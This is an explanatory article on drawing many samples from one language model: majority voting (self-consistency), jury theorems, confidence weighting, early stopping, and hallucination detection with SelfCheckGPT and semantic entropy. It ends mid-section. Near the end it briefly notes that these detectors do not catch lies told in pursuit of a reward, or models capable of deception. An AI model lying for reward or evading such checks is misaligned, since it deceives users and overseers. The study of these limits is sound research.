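# Repeated sampling from one language model as a source of evidence

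## Drawing many answers from one model, and what independence means

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it often writes different replies to the same question because most systems choose each word partly at random. Repeated sampling means sending one question to one model many times and comparing the replies. If nineteen out of twenty replies give the same answer, that agreement may be a reason to trust the answer more than a single reply. How much more depends on what the agreement is evidence of, since all twenty replies come from the same model and share its systematic mistakes.

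### From tokens to a final answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) draws this as a tree, in which the reply "cats are playful." is one path from the root. The complete paths and their probabilities make up the model's predictive distribution for that prompt. The distribution is too large to write out in full because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the reply.

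The software can use the model's probabilities to pick each token in several ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same reply. It can also miss good replies because it never follows a less probable token. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.2 turns up about one time in five. Xiao and Zhu describe two common variants that first discard the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Samples therefore come from the model's distribution as modified by these settings.

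On questions harder than a simple lookup, models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, so researchers have to separate the answer from the reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted their models with worked examples that gave the answer after a fixed phrase, "The answer is". A parser took the first number after that phrase for arithmetic questions and all the text after it for common-sense questions. In one of their examples, a model works out that a woman has 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each, and the parser keeps only the total, 18.

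Many different reasoning texts can end in 18. Adding up the probabilities of all of them gives the probability of the answer 18, and doing the same for every other answer gives the answer distribution:

P(answer | prompt) = sum, over all reasoning texts, of P(reasoning text and answer | prompt)

The modal answer is the most probable answer in this distribution, and greedy decoding does not always find it. Suppose a model can open its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the first opening always leads to the answer 26 while the other two always lead to 18. Greedy decoding follows the first opening and returns 26. But 18 has a total probability of 0.6, so it will be the most common answer in a large enough batch of samples.

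Nobody can compute the full sum, so people estimate it by drawing samples and counting how many reach each answer. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model gave its text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B model reached 74.4% with a plain count and 59.9% with the weighted one, not far above the 56.5% of greedy decoding. Weighting probably did worse because it counts probability twice. Probable texts already turn up more often among the samples, and multiplying by their probability lets a few of them dominate. When the researchers adjusted the weights for text length, the weights were nearly equal and accuracy was 74.1%, so weighting added little to the plain count. They took the near-equality as a sign that the model's probabilities did not distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

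Counting answers requires a rule for when two of them are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but free text requires a further test of whether two replies agree or contradict each other.

### What people do with the samples

The oldest of the three uses discussed here is choosing an answer. Self-consistency, the method of Wang and colleagues, samples several reasoning texts and returns the most frequent final answer. Their main experiments drew 40 samples per question. People commonly call the method majority voting, although the most frequent answer may appear in fewer than half of the samples.

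Agreement among samples can also serve as a measure of confidence. If 14 of 20 samples agree, a system can report 70% agreement next to its answer. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with the everyday idea that a person is more confident in an answer after reaching it by several routes.

To flag errors, a system treats disagreement among the sampled answers as a warning and holds the reply back, looks for help or passes the question to a person.

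A model could be good for one of these uses and poor for another, because each requires something different of the same count. A vote succeeds whenever the right answer is the most common one, whether it appears in 35% of the samples or 95%. A stated confidence must be calibrated, so answers with 70% agreement should be right about 70% of the time. Flagging requires only that wrong answers scatter more than right ones, even if the percentages are badly off.

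### When an observation is evidence

An observation supports a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | claim true) / P(observation | claim false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, when both probabilities are objective, the ratio objectively measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Multiplying the odds on a claim before the observation by the ratio gives the odds after it.

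Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on 60% of the questions where its usual answer is right and on 20% of those where it is wrong. Unanimity then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who began at even odds that the answer was right should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second model's samples are unanimous on 95% of questions in both groups. They agree far more often, but their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence that the answer is right, because it is just as common when the answer is wrong.

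### Two senses of independence

Two events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Whether two events are independent therefore depends on what we already know or hold fixed. I think most of the confusion about repeated sampling comes from people holding different things fixed.

 

When the model, prompt and settings are fixed and earlier replies are not added to the prompt, the replies are independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats extracted answers this way in a proof about voting. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes converges to the probability that the model gives that answer. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong one goes to 1 if the correct answer is more probable and to 0 if it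 is less probable.

The answers are no longer independent if we hold fixed only the truth about the question and treat the model's grasp of it as unknown. The facts shaped the training data, which shaped the model, and each answer depends on the facts only through that model. If one answer is wrong, the next is therefore more likely to be wrong too. For example, a model might err 90% of the time on half the questions in a test and 10% of the time on the other half. A random answer to a random question is then wrong half the time. But if the first answer to a question is wrong, the question probably belongs to the hard half, and a second answer to it is wrong 82% of the time.

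*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) describes errors as correlated across repeated samples from one model. This is consistent with independent draws, because the correlation appears across a set of questions of uneven difficulty, while the draws within any single question remain independent given the model.

The second sense is the one that matters for adding up evidence. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent given the truth. Each "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Ten of them multiply to about 58. (The jury theorem, an old result about majority votes, rests on this kind of independence.) If nine of the ten merely repeat what the first one said, the ratio for all ten is still 1.5. In general, a second opinion multiplies the odds by

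P(second opinion | first opinion, claim true) / P(second opinion | first opinion, claim false)

and this equals 1 whenever the second person is as likely to echo the first on a false claim as on a true one.

Philosophers have argued over how far this discounting should go for human experts. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, holds that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one thinker's belief. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the general rule against counting opinions that are not independent is not always true, and that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption.

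Samples from a language model usually fall short of Barnett's extreme case. An observer who has seen one reply, but never the answer distribution, cannot be certain what the second will be, so the second reply is informative. It gives direct information about the distribution, but it is evidence about the truth only to the extent that the shape of the distribution is, for instance if the model tends to concentrate its answers more when it is right.

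### One question, asked many times

Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, and a model asked for the year answers 1913 in 70% of its samples and 1931 in the other 30%. Someone who does not know the right year draws samples and estimates the share that say 1913. The standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true 70%, is about 14 percentage points after 10 draws, under 5 after 100, and about 1.4 after 1,000. The observer then knows very precisely how often the model answers 1913, but knows no more about when the bridge opened than someone who was simply told the 70% figure. Given that figure, the next draw has a 70% chance of being 1913 whether the bridge opened in 1913 or in 1931, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

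Voting makes errors more likely here. A single draw is wrong 70% of the time, the majority of 11 draws about 92% of the time, and the majority of 101 draws more than 99.99% of the time. Shen and Yao explain that, in general, whether a vote succeeds in the long run depends on the model's accuracy on the question and on how concentrated its wrong answers are on a single alternative, neither of which changes with the number of samples.

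Statisticians separate two parts of an error like this. Variance is the scatter from one draw to the next, here the switching between 1913 and 1931. Bias is the error that remains after the scatter has averaged out. The example allows exact figures if one averages the years instead of voting. The model's average answer is 1918.4, which is 12.6 years too early, and the variance of a single draw is about 68. The expected squared error of an average of n draws is the square of the bias plus the variance divided by n:

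expected squared error = 12.6² + 68 / n

One draw gives about 227, ten draws give about 166, and no number of draws gets below 159, because more draws shrink only the second term.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a real case in which language models emulate the votes of individual people. Claude, Anthropic's model, gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3 to 99.6% of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84 to 90%. These figures show that the variance was small, but they don't show bias, because a model that was always right would be just as consistent. The errors that remained are evidence of bias because extra runs did not reduce them. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, the error after five runs was statistically indistinguishable from the error after one.

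A remark Ludwig Wittgenstein made about memory also applies to repeated sampling from one model. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks it by recalling a page of the timetable. He writes that justification means appealing to "an independent authority" ("something independent" in Elizabeth Anscombe's older translation). If nobody can test the remembered page for correctness, it cannot confirm the remembered time. He compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

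If a figure is smudged in one copy of a newspaper, a second copy may show what the editors meant to print. Sampling a model again can similarly reduce variance by correcting a slip in one reasoning text. Neither helps with an error that all the copies or samples share. But the comparison is too harsh on repeated sampling in one respect. Copies of a newspaper match whether the story is true or false, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A model's samples agree on some questions and differ on others, and researchers can measure whether they agree more often when the model is right.

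## The case for taking a majority vote

A hard problem usually has several valid solutions that all reach the same answer, while a mistake can happen at any step and lead to many different answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning processes, even when they vary, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. If they are right, the most common answer among many samples is more likely to be correct than the answer from a single sample.

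In one of their examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rode between the stops. In its greedy reply, PaLM-540B ignored the second stop, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In two sampled replies it got 25, once by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and once by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often errors follow this pattern.

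Their prompts held eight worked solutions for arithmetic questions and four to seven for common-sense ones, and they sampled PaLM's replies at temperature 0.7. Written as a formula, the vote over the extracted answers is:

chosen answer = the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require training a second model or labeling any data.

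### The likeliest path and the likeliest answer

Voting can beat greedy decoding when the most probable reasoning path leads to a wrong answer but several less probable paths lead to the right one, as in the earlier example with the answers 26 and 18. The right answer in that example had a total probability of 0.6, so even one random sample is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote among 11 samples is right about 75% of the time.

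Wang and colleagues also compared majority voting with taking the answer from the most probable reply, using equal numbers of samples from a version of GPT-3. Both methods became more accurate with more samples, but voting improved much more. Since the number of samples was the same, the advantage came from adding up the reasoning paths that led to each answer.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that decides between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement of his result. If each juror has the same probability of being right, above one half and independent of the other jurors, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of jurors increases.

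The independence condition is hard for people to meet. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses and sit in the same noisy room, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A theorist can restore independence by holding all these shared influences fixed, but some of the fixed circumstances will mislead the jurors, who are then no longer right more than half the time. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

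Once the model and the question are fixed, repeated samples are independent, so whether Condorcet's jury theorem applies depends on its other condition, that each sample is more likely to be right than wrong. This has to hold for each question separately. On a two-option question, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be right if the model answers correctly in 60% of samples, but more likely to be wrong if it does so in only 40%.

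Most questions have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. It assumes that each voter chooses independently and is more likely to pick the correct option than any other single option. The correct option is then the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as voters are added. This can hold even when each voter is right much less than half the time. If there are k options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, any probability of being right above 1/k is enough.

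For example, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. One sample is right 30% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote among 10 samples is right about 57% of the time, and a vote among 40 is right about 92% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses a 30% case to explain why voting can work for a model that is usually wrong. This depends on the errors being scattered. If a single wrong answer had probability 0.4, it would win the vote given enough samples.

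The number of samples a vote needs depends mostly on how far the right answer leads its nearest rival. The table gives some of the chances that List and Goodin calculated.

| Probability of the right answer | Probabilities of the wrong answers | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 75% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 53% | 56% | 58% |
| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 51% | 88% | 97% |
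| 0.34 | 0.33, 0.33 | 27% | 34% | 36% |

A group of voters who are each right 35% of the time, with their errors scattered among the wrong answers, will be far more accurate by vote than a group who are each right 51% of the time but have one wrong answer that is almost as popular. The figures in the last row start below 34% because List and Goodin count a tie as a failure.

### Where voting paid in 2022

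Voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by about 18 percentage points, which was among the largest gains. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.3%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

A likely reason for the small gain is that many common-sense questions depend on a single fact or judgement, which the model repeats in every sample. Arithmetic problems take several steps, and the model can make a random slip at any step that it won't repeat in other samples. The StrategyQA result fits this explanation, since its yes-or-no questions require the model to combine several facts, and accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. High starting accuracy doesn't explain the small gain, because PaLM also started at 79.0% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, and rose to 86.6%. The multiple-choice format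 doesn't explain it either, since AQuA has the same format. But these datasets differ in many ways, and the comparison wasn't designed to isolate the cause.

Voting also needs a model that is right often enough. It raised the GSM8K score of UL2-20B, the smallest model in the study, from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a test of whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips, UL2-20B scored 50.4% with one greedy reply and 50.5% with a vote among 40. The coin result is consistent with the jury theorem, since adding voters who are no better than chance doesn't help.

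A correct vote does not guarantee correct reasoning. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, its samples correctly answered no, but Wang and colleagues noted that their population figures were slightly off.

### Results with newer models

Recent models solve most of GSM8K in one attempt, so voting now helps more on harder problems and with weaker models. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) compared one reply with a vote among ten. Voting raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 95.9% to 96.9% on GSM8K and from 65.1% to 68.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained much more on MATH, rising from 39.4% to 52.5%. On CommonsenseQA, the larger model improved only slightly, from 84.4% to 84.7%.

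*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2025) reports results for majority votes among 512 samples from models that write out very long reasoning before they answer. Voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 78.9% to 92.9% on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a gain of about four problems in a set of only 30. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B went from 68.9% to 72.2%. The baselines here are averages over single random samples, whereas Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

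Such votes take a lot of computation. Raising the smaller Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on a 2025 mathematics competition took 511 extra replies per question, or 100 million extra tokens in all. Even so, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists self-consistency among the usual ways of improving a model's output by using more computation on each question. Fu and colleagues note that accuracy can also fall as the number of samples grows, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports harm to small models on most hard science problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore overstates the benefit when it claims that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples.

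### Weighting the votes

A plain vote treats a careful solution and a muddled one alike. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, gave more weight to the replies in which the model was more confident. After each reply they asked the same model to rate it as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and took the probability of the token "1" as a confidence score cᵢ. Each sample's vote then counted as

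weight of sample i = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

where T is a setting unrelated to the sampling temperature. A very large T makes the weights equal and gives back the plain vote, and a T near zero leaves only the most confident reply. The researchers tuned T on a tenth of the questions.

Across nine models and four datasets, a plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match the accuracy of a weighted vote over 10. When both used 10 samples, the weighted vote was more accurate by only a relative 1.1%. Accuracy rises slowly after the first few samples, so a plain vote needs many more to make up even this small difference.

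Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confidence tends to be higher for right replies than for wrong replies to the same question, which good calibration does not guarantee. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and that reports those figures as its confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every reply to a given question gets the same weight, so weighting doesn't change the result. In their experiments, the best-calibrated of four confidence scores saved the fewest samples. The most useful score ranked a right reply above a wrong one to the same question 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

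Fu and colleagues used the token probabilities within each reply to measure confidence, then discarded the least confident replies before a weighted vote. Keeping only the tenth of replies with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens raised one model's accuracy on HMMT from 69.6% to 83.9%. The same rule lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. They warn that a vote among so few replies can go wrong if the model's most confident replies are mistaken.

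Later tests found smaller effects. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that similar weighting barely changed the vote at 128 samples per question, except with the harshest filtering. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), the plain vote accounted for most of a weighted vote's performance. However, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that votes weighted by a stated score from 0 to 10 beat plain ones in a small test of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, and advises checking the method on the intended task before using it.

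A learned rule can replace the weights. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model on five features of each candidate answer, including its share of the votes, its length and how much the reasoning behind it overlapped. They wanted to recover right answers that narrowly lose the vote. When they asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, for instance, 47 samples named Stephen King and 42 named Dean Koontz, the actual author. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, ranking 18 samples beat a plain vote among 99. The method needs training questions that have known answers and resemble the ones it will be used on. A ranker trained on PopQA averaged 52% on a set of maths problems, against 60% for one trained on maths.

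### Voting on free text

Summaries, explanations and computer programs rarely match word for word, so counting identical replies doesn't work for them. Universal Self-Consistency, a method from 2023, puts all the sampled replies into one prompt and has a language model compare them. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes one such prompt, for finding the reply "most consistent with the majority of the responses".

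This assumes that the model can find the majority. Oh and Lee tested this on MATH, where the answers can also be counted directly. Llama 3.1 8B picked a reply from the largest group on 72% of questions, compared with 64% for a random pick. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 91%, compared with 84% for a random pick. They also found that the method sometimes picks a more accurate reply that disagrees with the majority. In those cases the improvement comes from the model's judgement of the replies, so it is not evidence for the value of agreement.

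Another approach turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the reply closest to the others. Oh and Lee trained embeddings for this purpose. Their method chose a reply with the most common answer on 94% of MATH questions with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one. The gains on free text were modest. On a set of programming tasks, the smaller model's success rate rose from 54.5% to 57.9%, while the larger one's stayed at 82.3%.

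*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that coherent replies cluster together and poor ones lie apart. This is the 2022 hypothesis with distance in place of an exact match. Distance can miss a small difference that decides whether a reply is correct. For example, two biographies that disagree only about a birth year may lie very close together.

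### Stopping early

Drawing forty samples is wasteful if the first few already settle the vote. Later work credits the basic method of stopping early to *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), and *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the earlier paper's rule. Let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and let θ be the leader's true share of the votes between them. The rule initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops once the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold.

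Suppose sampling stops once the probability that the leading answer would still lead after unlimited sampling reaches 95%. Four identical answers in a row are enough, because the probability is then about 97%. At eight votes to four it is only 87%, so sampling continues. Neither figure is the probability that the answer is correct, and four identical wrong answers would also stop the sampling.

In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a threshold for a clear lead. After n samples, the gap between the top two answers' shares must be at least 1.16/√n, or 18 percentage points at 40 samples. Their derivation treats the two answers' counts as independent, although a sample that votes for one cannot also vote for the other. When only two answers occur, the same test without that assumption requires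 a gap of 1.64/√n, or 26 points at 40 samples.

Another problem is that checking after every sample gives a lucky streak many chances to end the vote. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald designed for data that arrive one item at a time. The test compares the hypothesis that the leading answer's probability is above one half with the hypothesis that it is below, and restarts whenever a new answer takes the lead. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) distinguishes methods that certify an absolute majority from those that certify only the most probable answer. In the example with one right answer at 0.3 and seven wrong ones at 0.1, only the second kind can certify the right answer, because no answer has a majority.

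*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists other rules that use more than the vote counts. Some also use the model's confidence in each reply, so they depend on the same assumptions as weighted voting. Others move samples from easy questions to hard ones, so they need an estimate of difficulty. Early stopping can also take longer than a fixed vote, even as it saves computation. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) points out that most such methods generate replies in small batches and wait for each batch to finish, whereas a fixed vote can generate all its replies at once. It proposes starting all the replies together and cutting off the unpromising ones partway through.

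## The case for reading disagreement as a warning

Using disagreement to flag errors rests on a claim about how models fail. In the words of *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), "models that know the answer should produce mutually consistent outputs", while hallucinated ones tend to diverge. (A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support.)

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) traces this disagreement to training. Lionel Messi probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". It has no definite information about John Smith, so after "John Smith is a" it spreads its probability over many words, and each sample may give him a different job. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a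 model that names Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver when asked for the capital of Canada.

Disagreement also has a logical advantage over agreement. If ten samples give three incompatible answers, at least two of those answers are wrong, however reliable the model is, whereas ten matching answers could all be right or all be wrong.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues checked whole passages, in which some sentences may be true and others invented. They generated each passage at temperature 0, then sent the same prompt to the model 20 more times at temperature 1 and compared every sentence of the passage with every new sample. A sentence scores near 0 if the samples support it and near 1 if they contradict it.

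They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- The first finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using a similarity measure called BERTScore, and subtracts the average similarity from 1.
- The second writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them once from the response and once from each sample, and counts the mismatches.
- The third counts words across the response and all the samples, and scores the sentence by its rarest word.
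- The fourth uses a smaller model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text entails or contradicts another. The score is the average probability of a contradiction.
- The fifth asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, so 15 noes, four yeses and one unclear reply give a score of 15.5 / 20, or 0.775.

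For the test, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, whose real articles were among the longest in a set of biographies. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly false, and 40% entirely made up.

The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are flagged correctly, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging gets a score equal to the target class's share of all sentences, so the other scores in the table mean little without the random baseline in the first row.

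| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Made-up sentences, leaving out wholly made-up passages | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, average | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities, least probable token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| Samples: sentence similarity | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Samples: questions | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| Samples: rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
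| Samples: NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Samples: asking a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

The 93.4 is less impressive than it looks because nearly three quarters of the sentences were inaccurate. The middle column is the harder test, and the best method scored only 53.2 there. The results also depend heavily on how the samples are compared. In the first column, the probability of GPT-3's least probable token, which requires no extra samples, beat three of the five sampling methods.

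When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the best method's score in the first column barely changed. In the middle column, which covers passages where the model mixed fact with invention, it rose from 53.2 to 65.3. The samples were therefore a poorer substitute for a reference text on those passages.

More samples helped, but with diminishing returns. The method's scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.76 with the annotators' scores when it used four samples and 0.78 when it used twenty. The researchers acknowledge that the best version takes a lot of computation. Checking a typical eight-sentence passage against 20 samples requires 160 queries to a language model. They also caution that their passages were mostly about individuals and that a single sentence can mix true and false information.

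### Semantic entropy

For short answers, researchers can measure the spread directly. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as more outcomes share it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this is difficult to apply to text, because "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" count as different outcomes. Entropy is therefore above zero when a model splits its probability between the two sentences, even though the model is not uncertain about the capital.

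Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A natural language inference model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers, this model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage.

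The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, just as the answer distribution adds up reasoning texts, and computes the entropy from the totals:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group | question) × ln P(group | question), over all groups

Suppose ten samples answer the question of when a bridge opened, in six different wordings:

| Wording | Times drawn | Probability of the wording |
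|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 3 | 0.28 |
| It opened in 1931 | 2 | 0.17 |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1913 | 2 | 0.18 |
| In 1913 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1932 | 1 | 0.04 |

The three groups have probabilities of 0.54 for 1931, 0.24 for 1913 and 0.04 for 1932. These add up to 0.82 because the samples missed some of the wordings the model could have used. A later version of the method, by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.66, 0.29 and 0.05. The semantic entropy is then about 0.78. (The published method also adjusts the probabilities for the length of each answer, which this example leaves out.)

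Users can't see the probabilities of many commercial models, so Farquhar and colleagues also offer a discrete version that only counts samples. The groups here have six, three and one of the ten samples, which gives an entropy of 0.90. Without grouping, the six wordings would give 1.70, and most of the difference comes from phrasing. With ten samples, entropy can range from 0, when all ten mean the same thing, to 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning.

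Semantic entropy uses more of the answer distribution than the agreement rate does. If six of ten samples agree and the other four share a different answer, the discrete entropy is 0.67. If the other four each give a different answer, it is 1.23, although the agreement rate is 60% in both cases.

### The original results

Both papers report the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model from Meta, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

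The method worked because the samples varied more in meaning when the model's answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The gap was much smaller on CoQA, at 1.77 against 1.27. Since the average for wrong answers on CoQA was only 1.77, the method must have put all ten samples in one group on at least 23% of those questions, leaving no disagreement to detect.

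Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test with six open models and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. They withheld the supporting passages that come with some of the questions, since the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROC values were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
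| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it other sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. But an AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five randomly chosen pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher entropy.

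Some of these mistakes come from how the method groups answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The year does not entail the exact date, so the method put the two in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Kernel language entropy, a variant described in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), avoids this all-or-nothing grouping by using degrees of similarity between answers.

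Longer texts need extra steps because a regenerated sentence may describe a person's family where the original described their job. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers measured the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

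### The errors that the method leaves out

Farquhar and colleagues use the word "hallucination" in their title, but their method targets only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, after identical instructions.

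The paper's opening section excludes other errors, including lies told "in pursuit of a reward", systematic failures of reasoning, and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained common misconceptions. According to that section, the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". The discussion section repeats the exclusion for models that are confidently wrong. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that semantic entropy gives no protection against a model capable of deception.

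The AUROC of 0.790 nevertheless covers wrong answers of every kind, since the researchers had no separate labels for confabulations. They therefore call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects the errors it was built for. They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect consistent errors too. This is weak evidence about how common consistent errors are, since the classifier may have done worse because it was simple and was trained on 400 questions per dataset. Later researchers have tested detectors on consistent errors directly.

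The method can also raise false alarms on questions that have several good answers. For example, a model that knows every river in France would have high semantic entropy when asked to name one. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not separate uncertainty in the data itself from uncertainty caused by limited information.

### What the method does without

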